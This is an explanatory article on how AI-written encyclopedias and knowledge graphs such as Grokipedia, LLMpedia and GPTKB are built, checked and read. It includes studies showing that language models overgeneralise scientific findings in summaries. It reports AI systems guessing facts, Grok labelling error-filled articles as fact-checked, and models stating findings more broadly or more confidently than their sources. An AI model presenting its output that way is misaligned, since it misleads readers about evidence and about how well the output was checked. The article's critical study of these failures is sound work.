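# Are AI-generated knowledge bases reliable? How wikis written by language models are made, checked and read

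## What an AI-generated knowledge base is and what makes one reliable

An AI-generated knowledge base is a reference resource, such as an encyclopedia, a wiki or a database of facts, whose content comes mainly from a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. A generated page is one article or entry in it. The most visible example, Grokipedia, has more than six million articles. Others cover a single specialist field or exist mainly for researchers to study. Both people and other AI systems now consult these works (Posztos, 2026, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*), so an error on a generated page can reach someone who has never opened that page.

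Reference works written by people are slow and expensive to produce, and the literature they summarise keeps growing. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) cited an average of 516 papers a day arriving at one preprint server in May 2022, and proposed that a language model could write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles. Machine writing is also cheap. A basic page in Longterm Wiki, a site on AI safety, costs its developer about $3 to $6. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that one database of 101 million short factual statements cost $3,500 and took 27 hours to produce. Checking one statement every second, day and night, would take a person more than three years. At that scale nobody rereads the output, which raises the question of how far a reader can rely on it.

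### How a language model writes a reference page

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares this training to repeatedly playing a fill-in-the-blank game. The model writes by predicting one word after another. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and it contains no list of facts that an editor could open and correct.

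Parametric memory is what a model can state from those weights alone. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that facts stored this way may blend together. The alternative is retrieval, in which a search system fetches documents and the model receives their text as part of its input and writes from it. Retrieval needs extra machinery, but Taylor and colleagues, whose own model worked from its weights, expected that larger models would probably also need it for very specific facts, such as the sequence of a particular protein.

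If the model wrote a statement from a retrieved document, the page can cite that document. A statement from parametric memory has no such source, so a reference added afterwards is at best a text that happens to agree with it. Many systems mix the two. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) explains that STORM, a program for writing Wikipedia-style articles, drafts its cited sections from both parametric memory and retrieved references. A footnote at the end of a sentence therefore doesn't guarantee that everything in the sentence came from the cited source.

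A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up, with no basis in its sources or in fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the problem to before chatbots, when translation and summarising programs also produced plausible text that their input did not adequately support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to both training and testing. Training leaves errors wherever a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts. Most tests then reward guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for an admission of uncertainty. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" has an expected score of zero. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests end up with a model that guesses. This is especially awkward in an encyclopedia,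 where a guessed date of birth reads the same as a well-documented one.

Many errors in AI-generated articles have causes other than invention. In November 2026, Adair (2026), the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, described Grokipedia's two articles about him in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. One had merged him with a baseball coach of the same name. The other was about the right man, but he counted 32 errors in it, only seven of which looked like invented details. A check for invented details alone would have missed most of the errors.

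To measure accuracy, researchers usually split a page into atomic claims, single statements that they can check one at a time. "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett and studied at Tufts" contains two. A judge, either a person or another model, compares each claim with evidence and gives one of three verdicts: supported if the evidence confirms the claim, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and unverifiable if the evidence does not settle it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, compute two scores from these verdicts:

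- true rate = supported ÷ (supported + refuted + unverifiable)
- precision = supported ÷ (supported + refuted)

If a page has ten claims, of which six are supported, one is refuted and three are unverifiable, its true rate is 60% (six of all ten) and its precision is 86% (six of the seven that were either supported or refuted). Readers need to know which measure an accuracy figure uses before they can interpret it.

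Some knowledge bases contain no prose. A knowledge graph, for example, is a database of entities joined by labelled relations. Each entry, known as a triple, has the form subject, relation, object. Munich is a city in the triple "Europe, hasMajorCity, Munich" but a film in "Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich". A triple is convenient to check because it is a single statement, but it lacks the surrounding sentences that would tell a reader which Munich it concerns or how certain the fact is.

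### Four kinds of resource

Grokipedia is the leading example of an AI-generated general encyclopedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that it opened with roughly 885,000 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, drafts and maintains the entries. The label "AI-generated" needs some qualification, because *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles it collected from the first release derived from Wikipedia's text. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) observes that later versions appear to depend on that text less directly. Adair, who would give the writing a D, credits Grokipedia with finding details and context that Wikipedia often lacks. He says Wikipedia's article on him has no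 errors but dwells on trivial events and leaves out all criticism of his work.

Specialist wikis cover one field in more depth than a general encyclopedia. Longterm Wiki covers AI safety and the organisations around it from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight. Its developer describes it as experimental, somewhat opinionated and written entirely by machine. It contains many percentages and letter grades, and the developer has warned that a figure without a citation may well be the model's guess.

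LLMpedia is a research encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that three families of models wrote from parametric memory. Saeed and Razniewski deliberately left out retrieval because giving a model outside passages makes it hard to separate what the model had already stored from what it took from the passages.

GPTKB applies a similar approach to a knowledge graph. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents the current version, which holds 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, all drawn from a language model. Users can inspect the provenance of each statement, the record of where it came from and how it changed. They can see, for example, which candidates the model compared before it decided that two names referred to the same city. This is unusually open, but the record leads back to the model's own earlier output, not to a book or an article, so users need outside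 evidence to find out whether a triple is true.

These resources also differ in purpose. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the previous version, presents that version partly as a way to study the factual knowledge of language models. A false triple is a useful result in such a study, but it is an error for someone looking up a medicine or a politician.

### A short history

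Programs wrote encyclopedia articles well before language models could. In 2002 a bot called rambot turned US census data into short Wikipedia articles about towns, and by 2014 Sverker Johansson's Lsjbot had produced 2.7 million articles, mostly on living things and geographical features. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, January 2018) described the first attempt to have a neural network write the opening sections of Wikipedia articles in new words from reference documents, using a dataset named WikiSum. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific literature, and advertised that it could generate wiki articles. The company took the public demo down on 17 November, after three days of complaints about plausible falsehoods. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, later said in VentureBeat's *What Meta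 learned from Galactica* (2023) that the gap between public expectations and the state of the research had been too big. STORM, described in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (February 2024), added a research stage before the writing, in which it simulated conversations between a writer who asks questions and an expert who answers from online sources. Grokipedia opened in October 2025 and is still online despite heavy criticism. In March 2026 English Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for copy-editing and translation.

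### What readers expect, and four tests

Liu and colleagues treat Wikipedia as a collection of summaries drawn, in principle, from every reputable document on a subject, and they note that an article which follows the site's guidelines should have citations to support it. Readers thus expect a reference work to report what other sources have established rather than new findings, to cite those sources, and to be corrected when it is wrong. An analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, quoted by DiResta and Robertson, argues that Wikipedia's openness makes bias "visible and contestable", whereas bias in machine-written text is hidden in the model's behaviour. These expectations lead to four tests: whether the claims are true, whether readers can verify them, whether the text preserves the doubts in the research, and whether errors are corrected.

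Truth is the most familiar part of reliability, and the three verdicts on atomic claims measure it directly. But a count of true and false claims can miss bias, because an article can be slanted by which facts it includes or leaves out, even if every claim in it is true. Posztos found that for nine in ten Republican politicians, Grokipedia's biography reads as though its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's, while for Democrats this was so only about half the time. He concludes that Grokipedia places the most liberal politicians further left, and the most conservative further right, than Wikipedia does.

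A statement is verifiable if a reader can get from it to a source that supports it. Even a true statement is unverifiable if nothing on the page leads to evidence for it, and a citation alone does not make a statement verifiable. Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact, judged Grokipedia's sourcing to be error-prone where its entries differ from Wikipedia's. For example, the entry on the Canadian singer Feist said her father died in May 2021 but cited an article from 2017.

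Research findings usually come with hedges, words that limit how certain or general a claim is. Suppose a small trial suggests that a drug may lower blood pressure in older men, and a generated page states that the drug lowers blood pressure. This is an overgeneralisation, a conclusion broader than the one in the source. The page's claim might turn out to be true, but the reader can't tell that it is still uncertain. Counting atomic claims is a poor way to detect this problem. Saeed and Razniewski asked their claim-extracting model for statements free of opinion and hedging, which makes each claim easier to judge but removes the hedges that need checking. Testing whether a page preserves the uncertainty in its sources therefore requires a separate comparison with the original research.

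The test of correction is how well a resource is kept accurate over time. Accurate statements can become outdated, and even careful authors make mistakes, so it matters who can change a page, how quickly, and whether outsiders can see what changed. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles and read their full edit history. Grokipedia's readers can only submit suggestions for Grok to decide on, and the site did not process them from late April until September 2026.

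A resource can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. LLMpedia has released every prompt, article and verdict, but its articles are not based on source documents. A page of guesses that all happened to be right would have a perfect true rate, but its readers would have no way to tell that it was accurate.

That last case points to a risk that remains even when the facts are correct. Few readers can check every sentence, so they depend on outward signs of care: a neutral tone, orderly headings, numbered references. In a traditional encyclopedia these signs carry some information, because people who take the trouble to produce them have usually read something first. A language model can produce them just as easily when nobody has read anything. Halupedia, a website launched in 2026, consists entirely of deliberate hallucinations but still has the form of an encyclopedia, with invented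 scholars and citations. On Grokipedia, both of the articles that Adair read, including the one that falsely said he had a career in minor-league baseball, had a label stating that Grok had fact-checked them. Even on a page without errors, the label would be just as misleading to a reader who took it to mean that a person, or at least something other than the system that wrote the article, had looked at the evidence. That reader would have no reason to be more careful with the next page, which may have the same tone and label but contain a false claim. The result is what researchers call overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

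## How generated wikis and knowledge graphs are built from papers

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a simple way to make a generated wiki. He put source documents into a folder and had a language model extract their contents and arrange them into pages, which the model updated as he added material. Newton, a technology journalist, describes this method in *An LLM wiki changed how I work* and shows the wiki he keeps on the subjects he covers.

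Larger projects follow a similar process with more steps. Software chooses a subject, gathers sources, summarises each one, drafts an outline, writes the page, links it to other pages, grades it, publishes it and later refreshes it. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake can reach the finished page without being marked as doubtful. Grokipedia would be the most useful example of this process, but xAI has disclosed no methodology for it, as Saeed and Razniewski point out. Detailed descriptions exist for STORM, LLMpedia and Longterm Wiki.

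### Choosing the subjects

LLMpedia, an automated encyclopedia, chooses its subjects by following links, whereas Wikipedia gets an article on a subject when somebody wants to write one. Saeed and Razniewski gave the model one starting subject, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led American military research during the Second World War, and asked for an article with links in it. The article on Bush links to Everett, Massachusetts, and to Tufts University. The model then writes articles on these subjects, and the links in those articles supply more. The program finishes every subject one link away from Bush before it starts on those two links away, an order called breadth-first search.

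GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote most of LLMpedia, put about 70 links into each article. Three filters determine which links lead to a new article.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Links in about a million articles | 70.2 million |
| Candidates entering the filters | 12.5 million |
| After matching of spellings | 2.29 million |
| After the model's judgement of what deserves an article | 1.65 million |
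| After merging of near-duplicates | 1.12 million |
| New subjects placed in the queue | 1.06 million |

The spelling filter ignores capitals and punctuation, so "U.S." and "US" count as one subject. It accounts for much of the drop in candidates, because many articles mention the United States, which needs only one page. The model then selects the remaining candidates that could support an article. It rejects "engineer", which would produce a thin page leading to other thin pages, and keeps "Office of Scientific Research and Development".

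The last filter looks for subjects that are different names for the same thing. It converts each subject into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. If the similarity of two subjects exceeds 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, the model reads roughly the first thirty words of each article and decides whether they describe the same thing. This merges Deutschland with Germany but keeps Apple Inc. separate from the fruit.

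The order of the filters creates a flaw. Suppose one article links to Dresden in Germany and another to Dresden in Maine, and both use only the name "Dresden". The spelling filter treats the second link as a duplicate, so the first Dresden keeps the page and the program never compares the opening words, which could have distinguished the two places. Grokipedia made the same kind of error when it merged Bill Adair with a baseball coach, although the cause of that error is not public.

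In a later paper about the LLMpedia website, Saeed and Razniewski warn that the expansion can also produce links to subjects the model has made up, so a page is no evidence that its subject is real. None of the three filters checks whether a subject exists. A fictitious research institute could pass them all because it has a distinctive name, sounds worthy of an article and duplicates nothing.

The website shows how each page came about. GPT-5-mini's page on the Association for Computational Linguistics, a learned society, contained 129 links, four of which became new subjects. GPT-5-mini had reached the society in four links from Bush, by way of the American Educational Research Association, while Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, reached it in three, by way of the computer scientist Calvin Mooers. Saeed and Razniewski started three families of models from the same seed and compared 120,000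 articles from each. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. Earlier work co-authored by Razniewski had found that changing the seed makes no more difference than running the same model again. The coverage of such an encyclopedia therefore depends mainly on which model wrote it, and a reader can infer very little about a subject's importance from the lack of a page on it.

### Gathering and summarising sources

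A system that writes from papers has to find them and get their text. LLMpedia skips this step because it works from parametric memory. Titles and abstracts are usually free, but the full text is often behind a paywall, and a program without access works from the abstract alone. An abstract gives the main result in a few sentences and seldom has room for caveats such as how many people left the trial or which outcomes did not change. A model that reads only the abstract cannot report the caveats it leaves out.

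Automatic checks at this stage tend to measure quantity. One small wiki, with 45 articles compiled from 141 sources, rejects any article that draws on fewer than two sources. That is a sensible safeguard for a project that spent a total of $3.54 on model use, but the rule only counts sources, so a journal paper and a press release about that paper would satisfy it.

The program then summarises each source, partly because several full papers take up a lot of space in a model's input and cost money to process. Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki*, for instance, lists a database that holds fetched sources and AI summaries. If a model writes a page from stored summaries, the page is a summary of summaries, and the model cannot recover a condition that the first summary left out. Experiments have found that models often drop hedges when they summarise.

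Errors can also come from retrieving the wrong document. A search for a study may return a news story about it, or a later paper that cites it in passing. A faithful summary of that document can still misreport the study, and checking the summary against the document will not reveal the error.

### Outlining and writing

STORM, developed by researchers at Stanford University, focuses mainly on the research before the writing. A model given only a topic's name tends to generate basic questions about what happened and when, while someone with a particular interest in the topic asks more searching ones. STORM therefore finds Wikipedia articles on related topics and has the model derive several perspectives from their tables of contents. For an article on a new tram line, these might include an engineer's perspective and that of a shopkeeper on the route.

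For each perspective, the program simulates a conversation in which the model plays both a writer with that outlook and an expert. The writer asks a question. The expert turns it into web searches, discards sources that Wikipedia's guidelines would rule out, and answers from the rest. Each new question builds on the previous answer, so the shopkeeper might ask how long the building works will last and then ask about compensation for lost trade.

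The model also drafts an outline from the topic's name alone, then revises it using the conversations. It writes the article one section at a time, using the collected references that best match that section's headings. Finally, it removes repetition and adds an introduction. A gap in the outline is hard to repair by then, because the program looks up references only for headings already in the outline.

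The developers asked ten experienced Wikipedia editors to compare STORM's articles with those of a simpler system that also searched the web and wrote from an outline. The share of articles that the editors considered well organised was 25 percentage points higher for STORM, and the share with broad coverage was 10 points higher. The editors also criticised STORM's articles for repeating the slant of their web sources, which the developers call source bias transfer, and for linking unrelated facts, which the developers call over-association.

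A claim-by-claim audit can miss over-association, where an article connects true facts in a way that no source does. Suppose a council approved a tram line in May and two of its members resigned in June. The sentence "the council approved the line, after which two members resigned" implies that the events are connected, but a judge who checks one claim at a time will mark both claims as supported because each is true.

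The editors read text from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and newer models may well handle tone better. But better prose does not remove the cause of source bias transfer, which is that the program writes from whatever its search returns.

LLMpedia's writing stage is simpler. The model proposes six or seven section headings suited to the subject and then fills them in. Saeed and Razniewski tested several ways to make the articles more accurate. In one version, the model first wrote a fact sheet about the subject, keeping only facts to which it assigned a confidence of at least 0.75, and also attached a confidence figure to each link. In a test with GPT-5-mini on 500 articles per version, this raised the true rate from 89.5% to 93.7% and cut the share of unverifiable claims from 6.0% to 2.9%. It also raised the cost of generation by about a third, or some $850 per million articles,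 so they left it out of the large runs.

When the model could reason for longer before it wrote, precision fell from 94.7% to 90.7% in the basic version and also fell in every other version. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to speculative detail that the longer reasoning introduced. The result comes from one small model writing without sources, so it may not hold for a system that can use the extra reasoning to compare documents.

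The instructions given to a model can also slant a whole encyclopedia. On a few topics, Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write from a left-leaning, a conservative or a neutral scientific standpoint. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) than the conservative ones, which used more of the vocabulary of development. Yet precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between standpoints. The instructions also applied to the outlines and the choice of links, so they influenced which subjects got articles. Without seeing the instructions, or articles written under different ones, a reader could check every sentence for truth and still miss the slant.

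### Linking, grading and publishing

Longterm Wiki's developer relies heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimates that a basic page costs $3 to $6 and a more polished one $10 to $30. The site's documentation, written when the wiki had about 550 pages, describes templates for different kinds of page and shared data files on people, organisations, publications and estimates. The information boxes on each page draw on these files, which keeps the site consistent. But one wrong entry can then appear on several pages, and a reader may take their agreement as confirmation.

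The site runs more than 20 automatic checks before publication. The documented examples test whether a page compiles, whether dollar signs display properly, whether diagrams are valid and whether linked entities exist. These checks are useful because models do invent links to pages that don't exist. But a working link can still lead to the wrong page, such as one about a different Dresden, and none of the documented checks compares a sentence with its source.

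The site also scores each page from 0 to 10 on focus, novelty, rigor, completeness, concreteness and actionability, and combines these into a quality score out of 100. Of the six, rigor is the one that reflects accuracy, because it covers the quality and precision of the evidence. Concreteness rewards specific content over abstract content, so a page with exact percentages might score well on it even if the percentages are guesses. Contributors may set the score only through the grading software. This stops authors from inflating their own pages' scores, but it also means that someone who spots a serious error can't directly lower the score.

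The February 2026 version of LongtermWiki's *Knowledge Base*, an index of the site's contents, put the scores next to one-line summaries. The entry for international coordination described its page as "only a React component placeholder with no actual content rendered" and added that its quality could not be assessed. React is a tool for building websites. The text looks like a grading model's note about a page it could not see, which the site published as the page's description. Saeed and Razniewski report that LLMpedia's article on the ancient city of Babylon by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, collapses into endless repetition, which anyone who opened the page would notice. In both cases, nobody had checked the result after the software finished.

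Other problems in the index are harder to see. In February 2026 it stated that AI control, a set of techniques for containing AI systems that might not be trustworthy, offers a "40-60% catastrophic risk reduction" under certain conditions. This can only be an estimate, because no experiment could have measured it. The summary for cyberweapons stated that GPT-4 could exploit "87% of one-day vulnerabilities" at $8.80 each, which is an experimental result. Neither summary cited a source for its figure, so only a reader who already knew the field could have told the estimate from the experimental result. The developer's warning that uncited figures may be the model's guesses is fair, but it appeared in an online post about the project, which readers who arrive from a search engine are unlikely to see.

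### Tracing figures back to their sources

The 87% figure comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, which Fang, Bindu and colleagues published in April 2024. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known security flaw that some users have not yet fixed. The researchers collected 15 of these and gave GPT-4 the public description of each flaw, along with tools for attacking it. GPT-4 successfully exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%).

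The number in the index is right, but the summary makes the study's findings seem stronger than they are. Readers would naturally take "87% of one-day vulnerabilities" to describe such flaws in general. Fifteen selected flaws cannot establish a rate for the many thousands that become public each year. The result also depended on the model having a description of each flaw, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model could find flaws by itself. Much stronger models have appeared since the study, so the figure may now understate what AI can do.

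Longterm Wiki has traced some of its own figures in the same way. It uses a language model to compare claims with the sources they cite, and it publishes the verdicts. Two of them, both dated 3 April 2026, concern its page *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content*. The page gave GPT-4 a hallucination rate of about 3% "according to recent benchmarks", but the checker found no such figure for GPT-4 in the cited source. The source did include an estimate by Vectara, an AI company, that popular chatbots hallucinate between 3% and 27% of the time. GPT-4 was among the best models when Vectara began to publish these rates, so 3% may well be correct, but a reader who followed the footnote could not have confirmed it.

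The other verdict concerns a broader claim. According to Longterm Wiki's record, the page said systems that retrieve from reliable sources hallucinate at rates of 2% to 18%, compared with 19% to 40% for conventional ones. The checker objected that the study gave rates only for its own chatbots. Some of these drew on Google and others on "CIS", probably a cancer information service. For conventional chatbots, the study gave a single figure of about 40%. As with the 15 vulnerabilities, the page had generalized from a particular result, this time from a handful of chatbots to a whole class of technology. A reader would again need to open the study to see this.

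The checker rated both claims "partial", meaning that the source supports them in part. It is itself a language model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, and can make mistakes, but its notes identify exact differences between claim and source, which a person can easily confirm.

### Refreshing the pages

A published page starts to go out of date immediately. In Karpathy's recipe, the model revises the wiki when new documents arrive. LLMpedia is a snapshot written between January and March 2026. Longterm Wiki rechecks its records against their sources and publishes the totals, which changed a good deal in six weeks. The April column below comes from Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, and the May column comes from a later version of it.

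| | 7 April 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,193 | 10,239 |
| Verified correct | 8,563 (70%) | 7,562 (74%) |
| With issues | 2,443 (20%) | 1,363 (13%) |
| Contradicted by the source | 381 | 141 |
| Outdated | 22 | 28 |
| Impossible to verify | 1,187 (10%) | 1,314 (13%) |
| Dead links | 38 | 265 |
| Displayed accuracy rate | 96% | 98% |

The site calculates the accuracy rate at the bottom by dividing the confirmed records by those that are confirmed, wrong or outdated. For May, that gives 7,562 ÷ (7,562 + 141 + 28), or 98%. Like precision, this rate leaves out whatever the checker could not verify. It also leaves out about 1,200 records that had issues but were neither contradicted nor outdated, presumably the partial ones, like the two claims about hallucination rates. If those counted as failures, the rate would be 85%. Confirmed records make up 74% of everything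 checked.

Contradicted records fell from 381 to 141, which suggests that the site acted on its own findings. It is unclear how much of the drop came from corrections, because the total number of records fell by almost 2,000 and the number of confirmed records fell too. The site may have removed or replaced many records. Dead links rose sevenfold over the same weeks, so readers could not verify the claims that relied on them.

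Updates can also introduce errors. If a program changes a figure on one page but not a sentence elsewhere that depends on it, the site becomes inconsistent. If it rewrites the whole page, it may lose a correction someone made to the previous version, unless the software stores corrections separately from the text.

### From a finding to a triple

Many of the records in these totals are single facts of the form "Headquarters = London". A program that builds a knowledge graph from papers reduces whole findings to that form. First, a model extracts the entities from a passage and names the relation between them, often from a fixed list. The program then decides which entities from different papers are the same and merges them, much as LLMpedia does with its links. Finally, it stores the resulting triples, each made of two entities and their relation, in a database that other software can search.

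Take the sentence "Drug X reduced symptom Y in 40 adults over six weeks." The model identifies a drug and a symptom. If the permitted relations are "treats", "causes" and "prevents", the nearest is "treats", and the result is:

(X, treats, Y)

The triple omits the number of patients, their age group and the length of the study. It turns a report of what happened once into a statement about what the drug does. It also replaces "reduced", which could mean a slight improvement, with "treats", which suggests that a doctor might reasonably prescribe the drug for the symptom. The original sentence doesn't say whether the study had a comparison group, which matters because many symptoms improve in six weeks without any drug. A careful reader could notice that omission in the sentence but not from the triple alone.

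Merging can make matters worse. Suppose a second trial, with 400 adults, finds that X works no better than a placebo. If the list of relations includes no way to record the absence of an effect, the program drops this result. Then a review article mentions the first trial, and the program extracts (X, treats, Y) again. Even if each extraction was defensible, the graph now has two sources in favour of the drug and none against. Yet the larger trial found no benefit, and the two favourable sources rest on the same 40 people.

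If the graph also contains (Y, symptomOf, Z), software that reasons over it might extend the error by inferring that X treats the disease Z. A painkiller relieves the pain of a broken leg without mending the bone, but a chain of triples does not include that distinction unless someone has built it in.

The remedy is to store more than three fields. Wikidata, the database that supplies many of Wikipedia's information boxes, lets editors attach qualifiers to a statement, which limit when or for whom it holds, and references, which record its source. A fuller record of the finding about X might look like this:

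| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Statement | X, reduced, Y |
| Population | 40 adults |
| Duration | Six weeks |
| Comparison group | Not stated |
| Size of the effect | Not stated |
| Source | Identifier of the paper, with the sentence quoted |
| Extracted by | Name of the model, with the date |
| Checked by | Nobody so far |

The fields down to the size of the effect keep the finding from being stated more broadly than it was in the paper. The rest record where the finding came from, so a reader can return to the original sentence and judge the extraction. The "not stated" entries matter as much as the others, because a blank field could mean either that the study had no comparison group or that the model overlooked it. These records also let the program keep the trial of 400 adults as a separate statement and show that the two statements disagree.

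Each extra field for qualifiers gives the model another chance to make a mistake, and the program can no longer merge two findings just because their subject, relation and object agree. Users also lose the benefit of the qualifiers if a search engine or chatbot takes only the central statement from the database and shows them (X, reduced, Y).

Even simple facts need qualifiers. In May 2026, Longterm Wiki's list of checked facts included "Market Share = 50%" and "Monthly Active Users = 200 million", and the checker had marked the second as outdated. With a date attached, a figure for monthly users would remain true of that month. Another entry gave the founders of an organisation as two strings of letters and digits, apparently internal codes for people, and the checker had marked it as unverifiable. The database may well have held the right people, but a checker cannot confirm that from the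 codes alone.

GPTKB's triples come from a language model rather than from papers. Its builders asked the model for facts about Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the entities in those facts, and so on, as LLMpedia later did with articles. The first version, built from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, reached 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. The next, GPTKB v1.5, was built from GPT-4.1. Saeed and Razniewski note that about 57% of its entities had no Wikipedia article, and that telling entities apart was a persistent problem in both versions. In *Mining the Mind* (2025), Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues examined GPTKB v1.5 and found that GPT-4.1's accuracy was significantly lower than earlier benchmarks had indicated, with inconsistency, ambiguity and hallucination among the major problems. Unlike benchmarks, which cover facts that people chose to test, GPTKB extends into obscure subjects,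 where the model's knowledge is thinner and evidence is scarcer.

Systems that extract triples from actual papers have an advantage here, because each triple can be compared with a passage. KARMA, which Lu and Wang presented in 2025, uses nine language-model agents to find entities, extract relations, fit them to the existing graph and resolve conflicts. Run on 1,200 biomedical articles from PubMed, it identified up to 38,230 new entities. A language model judged 83.1% of what it extracted to be correct, so about one extraction in six failed even with agents assigned to catch errors. The figure depends on what the judging model accepts as correct. A strict judge would reject (X, treats, Y) as a rendering of the trial with 40 adults, but one asked only whether the passage supports a link between the drug and relief of the symptom would probably accept it.

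## What happens to a research finding when a model summarises it

A clinical trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. When Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised the trial, it called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the dose, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. Unlike a triple, a prose summary has room for such details, so it matters how often models omit them.

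### How conclusions become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give the dulaglutide summary as one of many examples in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and compared them with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two experts marked each conclusion as either restricted to what the study had observed or broader than that in at least one of three ways. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and largely agreed with the experts.

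| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From the patients studied to a general rule | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, blood clots within 90 days were more common on aspirin than on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
| From past to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Coffee does not significantly increase extra heartbeats (GPT-3.5) |
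| From a description to a guide for action | Surgeons could safely perform a vein operation on patients with severe leg disease and no conventional surgical option | The operation is a safe and effective treatment option for such patients (DeepSeek) |

The most common change was to turn a finding into a general rule. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children, and readers of the summary find it just as hard to tell which patients a finding covers.

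Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in summaries as in the original abstracts. The models differed widely on a set of 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had a broad conclusion themselves.

| Model | Broad summaries out of 100, plain request | Broad summaries out of 100, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
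| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report the highest rate of overgeneralisation, 73%, for LLaMA 3.3. This is the difference between its 93 broad summaries and the 20 broad abstracts. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and the researchers recommended Claude for summarising science. But the gap between Claude and its rivals is less clear than this suggests, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 40 broad summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41, yet only ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the abstracts.

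When the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled compared with a plain request. Of the models that received both requests, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved when told to avoid inaccuracies. The researchers suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then keep thinking of it, but they did not test this explanation.

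A lower temperature helped, with the odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each word, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most likely one. Chatbot websites seldom let users change this setting, but a program that builds a wiki usually can.

These results measure how often a conclusion became broader, not how often it became wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence would have justified the broader statement, and they accept that science needs generalisations and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means now. Grawitch replies in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. Some of the changes are slight. One DeepSeek summary counted as an overgeneralisation because it said that weight-loss surgery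 "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated". An encyclopedia article written entirely in the past tense would be odd, and the present tense in the coffee example would mislead few readers. Omitting the 26 weeks from the dulaglutide trial is more serious, because a patient might take the drug for years.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all ten in the study, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

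In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to reword single sentences that reported scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or as a version suitable for *The New York Times*. Another model then judged which sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. In the main test of five models, most of them small, between 38% and 64% of paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded, as did 44% to 75% of the news versions. Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

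Larger models also changed the certainty of many findings, but in different directions. In the news versions, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty in 50% of cases and lowered it in 20%, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%. GPT-5.4 more often made findings sound weaker than the researchers had, lowering certainty in 31% of cases and raising it in 15%.

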